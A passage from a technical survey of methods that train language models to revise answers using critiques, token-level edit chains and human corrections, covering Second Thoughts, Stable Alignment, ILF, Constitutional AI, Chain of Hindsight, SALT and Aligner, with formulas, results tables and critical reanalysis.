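which means that $p$ has to be below about 26%. With the simpler reward the limit would be 33%. The new reward calls for somewhat more caution, but the simpler one doesn't encourage a model to give up right answers either.

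In practice, the difference was larger than calculated. The table shows the results as Xu and colleagues added parts of the method to Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are percentages of all questions, averaged over the three subjects.

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 2.68 | 45.40 |
| Reward for the final answer | 3.89 | 3.72 | 45.03 |
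| Reward for the change | 7.54 | 3.33 | 50.12 |
| With adjusted weights | 7.27 | 2.17 | 51.24 |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.11 | 1.68 | 53.00 |
| With a separate model to settle the answer | 13.54 | 4.58 | 55.59 |

Rewarding the final answer made the model revise its answers more often, but it spoiled almost as many correct answers as it fixed wrong ones. Rewarding the change led to many more wrong answers fixed than correct ones spoiled. Xu and colleagues point out that their reward varied more between attempts at the same question, which gives reinforcement learning more signal. This variation may matter more than the exact balance between caution and correction.

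The complete system had the highest accuracy but abandoned right answers more often than the untrained model, at a rate of 4.58% against 2.68%. The increase came with the last component, a separate model that reads the question and both answers and chooses which to give. It found many more corrections but also rejected many right answers. The version without this component is better if the main concern is keeping right answers, since its rate was only 1.68%.

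A larger penalty for leaving errors uncorrected also backfired. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, the model corrected far fewer errors and abandoned more right answers.

ReCrit's comments are easier to resist than many real critiques because they contain no reason to change the answer. The false alarms in Peisakhovsky and colleagues' tests, by contrast, each pointed to something specific in the summary. An editor has to check a false alarm like this against the article before rejecting it, and HelpSteer3's editor had almost no examples of doing this.

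## Chains of edits as training for values

DeFacto and HelpSteer3 both needed people to write critiques. Second Thoughts, a training method from 2022, does not. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Second Thoughts are Best*, start from existing collections of good and bad answers, and an algorithm works out which edits turn a bad answer into the good one. A language model then learns to write the edits and the corrected answer. (Ruibo Liu, who led this work, is not the Liu of DeFacto.)

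In an example from Ruibo Liu and colleagues, Sally finds a beautiful bracelet in her mother's drawer. In the bad answer she takes it without asking, and in the good one she asks about it and requests it for her upcoming birthday. The usual training method shows a model the situation and teaches it to write the good answer. Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained this way easily goes wrong when its prompt already contains something objectionable, whether written by a user or by the model itself. They therefore add the bad answer to the prompt, so that the model learns to recover from it. The situation is $x$, the bad answer serves as the draft $y_0$, and the good answer is the revision $y_1$.

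### Finding the cheapest edits

There are countless ways to edit one sentence into another. Second Thoughts allows only three operations: inserting, deleting or replacing a single token. Each operation has a cost, and the algorithm looks for the chain of edits with the lowest total cost. That total is the edit distance between the two texts.

Dynamic programming finds this chain by solving the problem for short beginnings of the texts and building up from there. Let $D(i, j)$ be the lowest cost of turning the first $i$ words of the bad answer into the first $j$ words of the good one. The last step must be a deletion, an insertion, or a match or replacement of the two final words, so

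$$D(i, j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1, j) + c_{\text{del}} \\ D(i, j-1) + c_{\text{ins}} \\ D(i-1, j-1) + c_{\text{rep}} \quad (\text{or } + 0 \text{ if the two words are the same}) \end{cases}$$

Take an invented example in which someone has found a wallet. The bad answer is "I will keep the wallet" and the good one is "I will return the wallet". If every operation costs 1, the algorithm fills in this table, with the bad answer running down the side and the good one across the top:

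| | (nothing) | I | will | return | the | wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| I | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| will | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| keep | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| the | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| wallet | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The edit distance is 1, the number in the bottom right corner. Tracing back how each minimum came about gives the chain of edits, which replaces "keep" with "return".

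Ruibo Liu and colleagues run the algorithm with five sets of costs, so that each pair of answers can yield several chains. The costs of inserting, deleting and replacing, in that order, are (1,1,1), (1,1,2), (1,2,1), (2,1,1) and (1,2,3). Under (1,1,2), replacing "keep" with "return" costs 2, as does deleting "keep" and inserting "return", so the program's rule for ties determines whether the chain has one edit or two.

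The five settings provide less variety than they seem to. Suppose a chain turns $n$ words into $m$ words, keeping $k$ of them and deleting $d$. It must then replace $n - k - d$ words and insert $m - n + d$, so its total cost is

$$(c_{\text{ins}} + c_{\text{del}} - c_{\text{rep}})\, d \;-\; c_{\text{rep}}\, k \;+\; \text{a constant}$$

where the constant depends only on the lengths of the two texts. For both (1,2,1) and (2,1,1), the cost is $2d - k$ plus a constant, so these two settings always favor the same chains. For (1,1,2) and (1,2,3), the bracket is zero, and both settings simply keep as many words as possible. That leaves three different settings out of five, unless ties come out differently.

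Different edit costs can produce very different chains. To turn "I will never tell" into "I will tell her", the lowest-cost chain under (1,1,2) deletes "never" and inserts "her". Under (1,2,1), the lowest-cost chain replaces "never" with "tell" and "tell" with "her". Both produce the right sentence, but only the first isolates the word that made the answer bad. The costs don't depend on a word's moral significance, so replacing "keep" costs the same as replacing "wallet".

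### Training on the edits

A small program translates each chain into English. For the wallet, the training text would contain the situation and the bad answer, then a separator, then "We edit the previous text as follows", the edit "replacing 'keep' with 'return'", and finally the good answer. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write everything after the separator. If $e$ is the chain, training minimizes

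$$-\log p_\theta(e, y_1 \mid x, y_0)$$

After training, the model receives a situation and a bad answer and writes both the chain and the corrected answer itself.

The chain for Sally's bracelet shows how mechanical the edits can be. The algorithm inserted "asks" after "Sally" and replaced "takes" with "about". A person would more likely replace "takes" with "asks" and insert "about", which is also one insertion and one replacement. The algorithm also replaced "without asking" with "upcoming birthday". This removed the fault from the sentence, but "upcoming birthday" only fills the same position and doesn't correct "without asking".

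Using several chains for each pair helped up to a point. On Moral Stories, the collection that contains the bracelet example, results were best with two or three times the original amount of training data, depending on the refinement that followed. Adding more chains did not help, perhaps because some of the five cost settings only repeat others.

### Making the answers fit the situation

Ruibo Liu and colleagues found that many of the model's answers were morally acceptable but had little to do with the situation. In one story, Jerry calls his friends pigs because they eat lunch together. In the model's corrected version, Jerry tells his friends his favorite ice cream is chocolate.

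They therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, which needs examples of what to avoid. To make these examples, they paired each situation with a good answer from a different one and computed the edits as before. The chain for Sally's situation might then end in an answer about a trip to the cinema, which is harmless but doesn't fit her situation.

The team tested two ways of using these negative examples. One is adversarial imitation learning, which trains a second model, $\pi_{\text{adv}}$, only on the negative examples. The main model $\pi_\theta$ then learns to write what the second model would not. At each step $t$, let $s_t$ be the text written so far and $a_t$ the next token. The quantity to maximize is

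$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[-\log \pi_{\text{adv}}(a_t \mid s_t) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The first term is about 0.7 if the adversarial model gives the token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if it gives 1%. Because the adversarial model has learned from answers that ignore the situation, it should assign high probability to moral phrases that would suit almost any story, and the main model learns to avoid them. Nonsense would also score well on this term, so the KL penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. The term with $\alpha$ rewards the model for being confident in its own choices. Ruibo Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 0.02. Higher values of $\alpha$ made the text more fluent but less similar to the good answers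 in the dataset.

The other refinement, value modeling, trains a classifier $f$ to tell the negative examples from the original ones. It reads the situation, the bad answer, the chain and the corrected answer, and estimates how likely it is that they belong together. This estimate becomes a reward, $r = \sigma(\log f(x, y))$, which the method spreads over the tokens. (In this formula, $x$ includes the bad answer and $y$ includes the chain.) If $f$ is a probability, the reward equals $f/(1+f)$ and so ranges from 0 to ½. The quantity to maximize is

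$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\, r_t\right] + \lambda\, H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

The texts come from the old model, and the fraction corrects for this. If the new model gives a token twice the probability the old model did, the token's reward counts double. The entropy $H$ is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, so this term encourages it to try alternatives. $\lambda$ was 0.6.

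"Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for expected reward and does not refer to moral values. Both refinements aim at coherence with the situation. The negative examples, like the original ones, end in morally acceptable answers, so neither refinement penalizes the model for an immoral answer. The model learns about right and wrong only in the supervised stage.

### How people rated the revisions

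Ruibo Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, which has about 345 million parameters, on three datasets. Moral Stories has 20,000 situations, each with an immoral and a moral action. MIC has 38,000 examples of questions to chatbots, with answers that people have checked against moral rules of thumb. The part of ETHICS on deontology, the ethics of duties, has about 25,000 examples of everyday requests with good and bad excuses for refusing them.

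For each dataset, 99 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated revised answers from 1 to 7 without knowing which system had written them. They rated how much each revision improved on the bad answer's alignment with human values, and how well it fitted the situation (coherence). The table gives the average ratings for alignment, then coherence.

| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
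| GPT-2, trained on all answers, good and bad | 2.48 / 2.96 | 2.88 / 3.89 | 2.11 / 4.02 |
| GPT-2, trained on good answers only | 2.70 / 2.54 | 2.51 / 3.35 | 3.90 / 4.93 |
| GPT-2 with DExperts | 4.47 / 4.40 | 4.68 / 4.78 | 4.30 / 3.91 |
| GPT-3 (175B), prompted | 3.28 / 3.96 | 3.02 / 3.76 | 2.96 / 4.19 |
| InstructGPT (1.3B), prompted | 4.20 / 4.89 | 3.92 / 4.80 | 3.06 / 4.34 |
| Second Thoughts, no refinement | 3.80 / 4.37 | 4.87 / 5.47 | 3.86 / 4.98 |
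| Second Thoughts, adversarial imitation | 4.55 / 5.13 | 5.40 / 5.99 | 5.04 / 5.47 |
| Second Thoughts, value modeling | 4.85 / 5.26 | 5.48 / 5.88 | 5.57 / 6.03 |

DExperts uses one model trained on good answers and another trained on bad ones to adjust the probability of each token. Two other baselines, which blocked or favored words from a list, had lower alignment scores than DExperts on all three datasets.

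With value modeling, Second Thoughts had the highest alignment score on every dataset. Learning the chains of edits alone did not achieve this. Without refinement, the model scored 3.80 on Moral Stories, below InstructGPT and DExperts, and it also scored below DExperts on ETHICS.

Value modeling rewards only coherence, yet it raised the alignment scores more than the coherence scores on all three datasets. On ETHICS, alignment rose by 1.71 and coherence by 1.05. The two ratings probably overlap. For example, a remark about chocolate ice cream is harmless but doesn't make up for calling one's friends pigs, so a rater may not see it as much of an improvement. When the refined model responds to the situation, the moral content it had already learned becomes relevant.

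Ruibo Liu and colleagues conclude from the comparison with GPT-3 and InstructGPT that making a model larger does not by itself improve its value judgments. But they had trained GPT-2 on thousands of examples from each dataset, while they gave the larger models only a prompt. For Moral Stories, the prompt was the situation, the words "Make the following sentence to align with morality", and the bad answer. The team deliberately put little work into the prompts because ordinary users wouldn't either. The comparison is a reasonable test of convenience, but it can't show which model is better at judging values.

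The size of the gap supports this reading. Second Thoughts with value modeling outscored InstructGPT by 0.65 points on Moral Stories, 1.56 on MIC and 2.51 on ETHICS. The gap is largest on ETHICS, which has the least obvious convention because the good answer is usually a valid excuse. When someone asks for help moving a couch, for example, the dataset's good answer is that a doctor has forbidden the speaker to lift things. A model trained on the dataset learns to write an excuse, while a model told to make a sentence "align with deontology" could reasonably offer to help.

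The paper's own results with larger models also count against the claim about size. On Moral Stories, the ROUGE-L score of Second Thoughts with value modeling rose from 26.73 with GPT-2 medium to 29.70 with Google's PaLM 8B and 31.58 with PaLM 62B. The larger models apparently learned more from the same training, although people did not rate these answers.

DExperts is a fairer comparison, because it used the same GPT-2 and the same data. The lead over it was 0.38 points on Moral Stories, 0.80 on MIC and 1.27 on ETHICS. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the chains, since DExperts had no reinforcement stage. To isolate it, people would have to rate answers from a GPT-2 that learned to turn bad answers into good ones directly and went through the same refinement. The paper compares training with and without chains only by automatic scores, which differ on Moral Stories by about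 three points of ROUGE-L at most.

### Do the chains help with other values?

Examples labeled for human values are expensive, so Ruibo Liu and colleagues tested whether training on one dataset carried over to others. They took models trained on one of the three original datasets and tested them on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on HHH, a small set of tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers. As a control, they trained a version without chains, which went straight from the bad answer to the good one.

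On TruthfulQA, refined models overtook InstructGPT after training on about a quarter of Moral Stories (5,000 examples) or MIC (9,500 examples). Results on HHH were similar, except that training on ETHICS helped little. The paper's best evidence for the chains is that removing them lowered the scores substantially, especially during the first pass through the data. The chains may help because a small model learns faster when the training text marks each change.

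The scores in this test measure ROUGE-L overlap with the reference answers, so they don't show whether the answers became more truthful or helpful. In the wallet example, the bad answer would score 80 out of 100 without any editing. The overlap in the actual tests was low, at roughly 30 out of 100 or less on TruthfulQA and 12 or less on HHH. A model could have gained a few points by matching the length and style of the references.

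### Correcting the chain by hand

A person can also change the chain before the model writes its final answer. One question in MIC is which item within five feet to use to put out a fire. The bad answer is "my hand", and Second Thoughts changed it to running and calling for help. Raters gave this 4.23 for alignment but only 2.51 for coherence, since it doesn't answer the question. A person then altered the chain to insert "will take something like sand". The model completed this as "I will take something like sand to avoid injuring myself", which scored 5.17 for alignment and 4.78 for coherence.

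Ruibo Liu and colleagues had people correct failed answers in this way, with up to three attempts for each. People also corrected the same errors with InstructGPT by prompting it again. The corrected answers from Second Thoughts scored 5.28 for alignment on Moral Stories, 5.22 on MIC and 5.16 on ETHICS, compared with 4.56, 4.62 and 3.47 for InstructGPT's.

InstructGPT received much less help than the model whose chain was edited. Its new prompt only asked it to make the sentence "better align with morality" or a similar standard, while the person editing the chain could supply the new answer. In the fire example, the sand was the person's idea. A fair test would have let people tell InstructGPT to suggest sand too. The experiment does show that the model responds to edits to its chain, which makes editing the chain a practical way for a person to intervene.

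### A chain in place of a critique

Second Thoughts is structured much like a joint editor. Both read a text, describe how to change it, and then write the revision. Second Thoughts uses the chain of edits $e$ in place of the critique $c$.

But a chain of edits leaves far less to decide afterwards than a critique does. If a critique says that the wallet belongs to someone else, the editor still has to choose between returning it, handing it to the police and looking for the owner. A model that has written the edit "replacing 'keep' with 'return'" has already made that choice and only has to write out the result.

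A chain of edits is therefore unlike chain-of-thought reasoning, where the answer is not yet decided. If chains help, it may be because they counteract copying, which was a problem for HelpSteer3's editor. A model that has to write the chain first must name a change before it has any text to copy. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could by counting unchanged answers with and without chains.

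A chain also records the changes but not the reasons for them. The wallet edit would be the same if the speaker had borrowed the wallet and promised to return it, or if a shop had delivered it by mistake. A critique could include the reason, which would also apply to a lost phone. A model trained on chains has to infer such reasons from many examples, and it may instead learn that certain words usually replace certain others. In DeFacto's terms, a chain is the most exact form of instruction, and DeFacto's joint editor did better with explanations than with instructions.

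A system may deliberately leave out the reason for an edit. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that learns how a user likes plans and emails by having a language model summarize the user's edits. In one example from its prompt, a user changes "Best regards," to "Thanks,". The prompt for edits to plans includes the instruction "Do not infer motives." A guessed motive could be wrong, and the assistant might then apply it to cases where the user wants something else.

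Writing out reasons doesn't guarantee better behavior either. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared models' stated values with the values their responses expressed. GPT-4o's responses matched its stated values at a rate of 0.451 when it answered directly and 0.422 when it reasoned step by step first. The experiment involved no edits or training, so it is only a reason to be cautious about assuming that an explanation would do better than a chain of edits.

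### From chains to feedback

Ruibo Liu's next method, Stable Alignment, replaced the chain of edits with feedback. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) obtained this feedback from a simulated society of 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid. One agent answers a question about a controversial or risky subject, nearby agents rate the answer and explain their ratings, and the first agent revises it. ChatGPT, as an outside observer, also rates the answers. Three societies discussed questions from a pool of 9,662 and produced 169,000 training examples.

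The model in training was Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B that follows instructions. It went through three stages:

1. In Imitation, it learns to prefer the best-rated of several answers to a question.
2. In Self-Critic, it learns to write feedback on an answer.
3. In Realignment, it reads a question with a bad answer and learns to write feedback followed by a better answer.

After Realignment, the model can work as a joint editor. It learns this from simulated opinions, which may carry the biases of the models that produced them.

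Imitation and Realignment use a loss called contrastive preference optimization. Let $L_i$ be the usual supervised loss on answer $i$, which is low when the model finds the answer probable, and let $r_i$ be the answer's rating. Training minimizes

$$L_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\big\{L_{\text{best}} - L_i + M\,(r_{\text{best}} - r_i),\; 0\big\}$$

with $M$ as a constant. Suppose the best answer has a rating of 7, another has a rating of 4, and $M$ is 0.5. The loss on the worse answer should then be at least 1.5 higher than the loss on the best one. If the losses are 2 and 3, the difference is only 1, and the model incurs a penalty of 0.5 (times $\lambda$). At 2 and 3.5, the penalty disappears. DPO uses only the verdict that one answer is better, while this loss also takes into account how much better it is.

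The main test had 200 questions. In an adversarial version, each question came with a bad answer, which is the situation Second Thoughts was designed for. People rated the answers from 1 to 10.

| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a bad answer attached |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no further training | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on good answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
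| Imitation | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Imitation and Self-Critic | 6.56 | 6.59 |
| All three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

The result for supervised fine-tuning supports the argument behind Second Thoughts. A model trained only on good answers scored 6.31 on ordinary questions but 3.49 when the prompt contained a bad answer.

Realignment added 1.64 points on the adversarial questions. Some of this gain must come from practice, because the model had trained on prompts that also followed a question with a bad answer. But realignment also added 0.79 points on ordinary questions, which had no bad answer to correct, so practice in revising seems to have improved the model's first answers too. The human ratings of Second Thoughts can't show this effect because every answer was a revision of a bad one.

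It is unclear how much the feedback contributed, because removing Realignment takes away both the feedback and the practice with bad answers. To separate their effects, one could train a version that goes straight from the bad answer to the good one, and another that writes a chain of edits in between. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested neither version and did not include Second Thoughts among their baselines, so there is no direct evidence that feedback works better than a chain of edits.

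### Edit sequences for other purposes

More recent work applies similar techniques to general text editing, without any moral content. *Beyond Replacement* (2026) teaches diffusion language models to insert and delete tokens. These models produce text by revising a block of it over several passes. The method compares the current text with the target, keeps the longest sequence of tokens that both contain in the same order, and trains the model on edits to the rest. The (1,1,2) setting in Second Thoughts also keeps as many tokens as possible. Neither method requires anyone to write the edits by hand.

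*DELA* (2026), which also concerns diffusion models, starts with imitation and refines afterwards, as Second Thoughts does. Its editor first learns to copy artificial edits, then edits found to improve a text. It then learns from preferences between possible edits, based on the texts they eventually lead to. One option is to stop and leave the text alone. In Second Thoughts, every training example has a bad answer that needs changing, so the model isn't trained to recognize an answer that is already good.

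In *Macro* (2026), edit distance helps to choose between finished texts instead of producing the steps between them. The task is to change a text so that a model classifies it differently, while altering as little as possible. One part of the score for a candidate $\tilde{x}$ is

$$1 - \frac{d(x, \tilde{x})}{|x|}$$

where $d$ is the edit distance from the original text $x$ and $|x|$ is the original's length. The best and worst candidates then form a preference pair for DPO. Counted in words, "I will return the wallet" scores 0.8 as a revision of "I will keep the wallet", but so does "I will keep the wallet forever". Edit distance can discourage unnecessary rewriting, but something else has to determine which small change is the right one. In *Macro*, that is whether the classification changes.

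## Correcting the output or changing the model

Correcting a model's outputs and changing the model itself overlap. Second Thoughts, by Ruibo Liu and colleagues, changes a model's weights, but the trained model still starts from a bad answer. Revisions from a critic and an editor can also become training data for the model that wrote the drafts.

A drafting model $\pi$, a critic and an editor together produce a final answer $y_1$ with probability

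$$\pi'(y_1 \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\, c} \pi(y_0 \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y_0)\; p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c)$$

Running the critic and editor requires generating a draft, a critique and a revision for every prompt. Researchers can instead train one model $\pi_\theta$ to write the revision $y_1$ directly from the prompt $x$, by minimizing the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)$ over many revisions. That average is lowest when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi'$, the distribution of the pair's revisions, so this training can at best reproduce what the pair would have written, including its mistakes. To do better, researchers have to discard the worse revisions first or add another training signal.

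### Training on revisions

Scheurer and colleagues fine-tune on revisions, a method they call imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). A model writes several revisions of each draft that received comments, then picks the one to train on.

Scheurer and colleagues derive this from an ideal distribution of summaries, in which the probability of a summary $y$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta R(y))$, where $R$ measures its quality. Nobody can sample from that distribution, so they sample revisions instead. Each revision should then count in proportion to its ideal probability divided by the probability that the process produces it. They cannot compute the second probability, so they assume it is the same for every revision. They also let $\beta$ grow without limit, which leaves only the best revision. For example, if two revisions have qualities of 0.8 and 0.7, the better one counts 2.7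 times as much when $\beta$ is 10 and about 22,000 times as much when $\beta$ is 100. The argument depends on $R$ being a good measure, but in practice $R$ was the model's own judgement, which picked revisions less well than taking the longest.

The team first tested whether models could follow feedback. Given a sentence with up to ten offensive words and a request to remove up to three of them, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.2% of the time, so the team used only the largest models for summaries.

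In the main experiment, annotators commented on 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts, naming the most important shortcoming of each. The drafts and revisions came from FeedME, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI did not let customers fine-tune FeedME, so the team trained the original GPT-3 on the revisions. The table shows how often evaluators preferred each system's summaries to human-written ones. The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points.

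| System | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| FeedME | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on FeedME's drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on revisions (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

Training on revisions instead of drafts added 4.0 points. The standard error of this gain is about $\sqrt{1.7^2 + 1.7^2} \approx 2.4$, so it could be due to chance. With only 100 comments, there was no difference between training on revisions and training on drafts, and ILF did worse than FeedME. The team's earlier study had found a benefit from 100 comments, but the researchers wrote those comments themselves and often stated what the summary should contain.

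The comments contribute even less. Evaluators preferred revisions to drafts 59.4% of the time when FeedME revised without a comment, 63.9% with one, and 69.1% when FeedME also picked the best of five. So about two thirds of a single revision's gain over 50% came from asking for a revision at all. The comments did direct the changes, since revisions written with a comment fixed the main shortcoming 49.6% of the time, against 30.8% without. But the team did not train a model on revisions written without comments, which would have shown whether the comments still matter after a model is trained on the revisions.

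The last row of the table adds a reward model trained on comparisons, which chose the best of 64 summaries for each post. (Its figure comes from a separate evaluation.) Using the reward model to choose among 64 summaries from FeedME, without training it on revisions, gave better results than any fine-tuned model that wrote only one summary. Choosing among many summaries therefore helped more than one round of ILF, and combining the two worked best. Scheurer and colleagues also cite later work that improved ILF by using an editor trained to follow feedback, like DeFacto's.

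### Critiques from a list of principles

ILF needs a person to comment on every draft. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those comments with a model's critiques. The researchers, at Anthropic, started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In one example, the prompt asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the same model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea.

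Each request for a critique and revision followed one principle chosen at random from 16 written principles, together called the "constitution". The cycle ran four times for each of 182,831 prompts. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all the revisions, adding ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained with human labels for harm. It was also less helpful than both. The larger improvement came from a second stage, in which a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles and its choices are used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. The finished model was less harmful than the one trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues describe the critique stage mainly as preparation that moves the model towards acceptable answers before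 reinforcement learning begins.

The researchers also tested whether the critiques were necessary by asking for revisions without them. Critiques helped small models but made little difference to the largest, which had 52 billion parameters. Its critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. They kept the critiques anyway, because critiques may make the model's reasoning easier to follow and help it notice subtler harms. Models trained on human preferences scored each further revision as more harmless but less helpful.

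### Learning from the draft as well

Both methods discard the draft before training, but *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Hao Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) keeps it. Its training text contains a prompt, the word "Bad" with a poor answer, and the word "Good" with a better one. For the iguana story, the bad summary would name Planet Earth II and the good one would not. The model learns to predict the answers but not the labels. In use, the prompt ends with "Good", and the model writes a good answer without starting from a bad one.

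Because the two answers are often similar, the model could learn to copy the first into the second, much as HelpSteer3's editor copied its drafts. To discourage this, the researchers randomly hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens during training.

Seventy-five people compared summaries from Chain of Hindsight with those from other training methods. Averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage, they preferred Chain of Hindsight to RLHF by 45.3% to 30.8%, and to ordinary fine-tuning by 44.0% to 28.2%; the rest were ties. The two leads are so similar that RLHF can hardly have improved on fine-tuning, which suggests the RLHF baseline was weak. A more informative comparison was with a model trained on single answers, each preceded by a "good" or "bad" label. Chain of Hindsight won by 42.3% to 29.6%, so training on good and bad answers together does seem to help.

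The feedback in these experiments consisted of templates filled in from ratings, such as "A good summary" and "a worse summary". It carries no more information than a preference pair, so the results provide little evidence about training on written critiques.

### Learning from corrections made at work

Some people correct a model's drafts as part of their job. Doctors and medical scribes, for example, use a system from the company Abridge to summarize conversations with patients, then fix the summaries for their records. In *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) trained on 1,279 of these summaries, from 70 visits to seven physicians. The edits changed only about 6% of the tokens in the finished summaries.

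Their method, SALT, aligns the draft with the corrected version using the same kind of dynamic programming as Second Thoughts. But instead of teaching the model to write the edits, it uses them to decide how to train on each token. If the model gives a token a probability of $p$, the loss is

$$\begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if the user kept or added the token} \\ -\log(1 - p) & \text{if the user deleted or replaced it} \end{cases}$$

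In the paper's example, a draft states that the "patient takes one aspirin daily", and the user changes this to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". SALT penalizes "takes", "one" and "daily", and reinforces everything else. The penalty for a deleted token is 2.3 if the model gave it a probability of 90%, but only 0.1 if the probability was 10%. One formula in the paper also penalizes added tokens, but this contradicts the paper's text and is probably a misprint.

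The table shows ROUGE-1 scores on the users' corrected summaries and on the data that the summarizer had originally learned from.

| Training | Corrected summaries | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edits | – | 36.07 |
| Corrected summaries only | 57.77 | 34.27 |
| SALT | 58.39 | 34.79 |
| Corrected summaries, with old examples mixed in | 59.57 | 35.55 |
| SALT, with old examples mixed in | 60.43 | 36.26 |

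Learning the new corrections made the model worse at its old task, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in one old example for every two new ones mostly prevented this and also improved the new summaries. The penalties added less than a point in either setting, but with them, words that users had deleted appeared about 5% less often than after training on the corrected summaries alone.

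Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with DPO, treating the draft as the rejected text and the correction as the preferred one. On GPT-2 (117 million parameters), SALT scored 0.394 on ROUGE-1, and DPO scored 0.379 or 0.372 depending on its settings. They attribute the gap to DPO penalizing the whole draft, even though most of its words were fine.

That can't be quite right, because DPO's loss depends on the difference between the two texts' scores. Words before the first edit have the same context in both texts, so their contributions to the scores cancel exactly. Later shared words have slightly different contexts, so their contributions cancel only in part. DPO therefore does little to penalize or reinforce words that the user kept, whereas SALT reinforces them directly. This may explain the difference, although a test on one small model is weak evidence about larger ones.

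Yao and colleagues warn that some corrections fix errors while others reflect personal taste, and that only those that fix errors belong in a model that everyone uses. A written comment can show which kind a correction is.

*ThoughtTrace* (2026) records users' thoughts about language models' answers and selects reactions that express dissatisfaction with an answer's relevance, presentation or scope. It drops reactions shorter than six words and uses the rest to guide rewrites of the answers, which become training data. A comparison dataset uses the messages that users actually sent as guidance instead. It is smaller because users express fewer complaints in their messages than in their recorded thoughts. A system that learns only from users' messages will therefore miss some of what they dislike.

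### A small corrector without critiques

*Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) corrects answers without changing the drafting model or using critiques. A single model $\mu$ reads a question $x$ and a draft answer $y_0$, then writes a corrected answer $y_1$. It is trained to minimize $-\log \mu(y_1 \mid x, y_0)$, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the draft added to the input.

Aligner's training data consists of about 50,000 examples. Various open models answered the questions, and GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and human annotators corrected the answers according to written principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. They left answers that already met the principles unchanged. As a warm-up, Aligner learns to copy answers exactly before it learns to correct them. Ji and colleagues found that this improved the final corrector. The warm-up may help because it leaves only the changes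 to learn. HelpSteer3's team, in contrast, had to train their editor not to copy.

The researchers trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied them to answers from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On two sets of safety questions, the 7-billion-parameter corrector improved helpfulness by an average of 21.9% and harmlessness by 23.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, but that figure averages tests of empathy and reasoning.) Llama 2 70B, which Meta had already trained for safety, gained only 2.4% and 4.1% in harmlessness on the two sets, and its answers became 6.6% less helpful on one of them. A small corrector can evidently make a larger model's answers worse when they need little correction.

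Ji and colleagues state that Aligner outperforms self-critique, in which a model is prompted to critique and revise its own answers, but their figures are mixed. With GPT-4, Aligner improved harmlessness more (26.9% against 15.3%), while self-critique improved helpfulness more (26.6% against 17.5%).

The Aligner paper also compares using a corrector with training the model itself on the same data. It tests Alpaca-7B trained in three ways against the original Alpaca-7B with Aligner correcting its answers. The table shows Aligner's advantage.

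| Alpaca trained with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +23.1% | +0.4% |
| RLHF | +24.4% | +21.9% |
| DPO | +49.1% | +0.1% |

Correction was at least as good on both measures, although its lead in harmlessness over two of the methods was negligible. But a second model revised each of the corrected Alpaca's answers, while the trained Alpacas answered only once. The comparison would have been more even if the trained models had revised their own answers. The two approaches can also work together, since most of the safety-trained models in the main test still improved with Aligner.

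Ji and colleagues identified a pattern in Aligner's internal activations that corresponds to correcting text instead of copying it. Adding or subtracting this pattern moved the output almost linearly between a near copy and a heavy rewrite, so an operator could make Aligner change less without retraining it.

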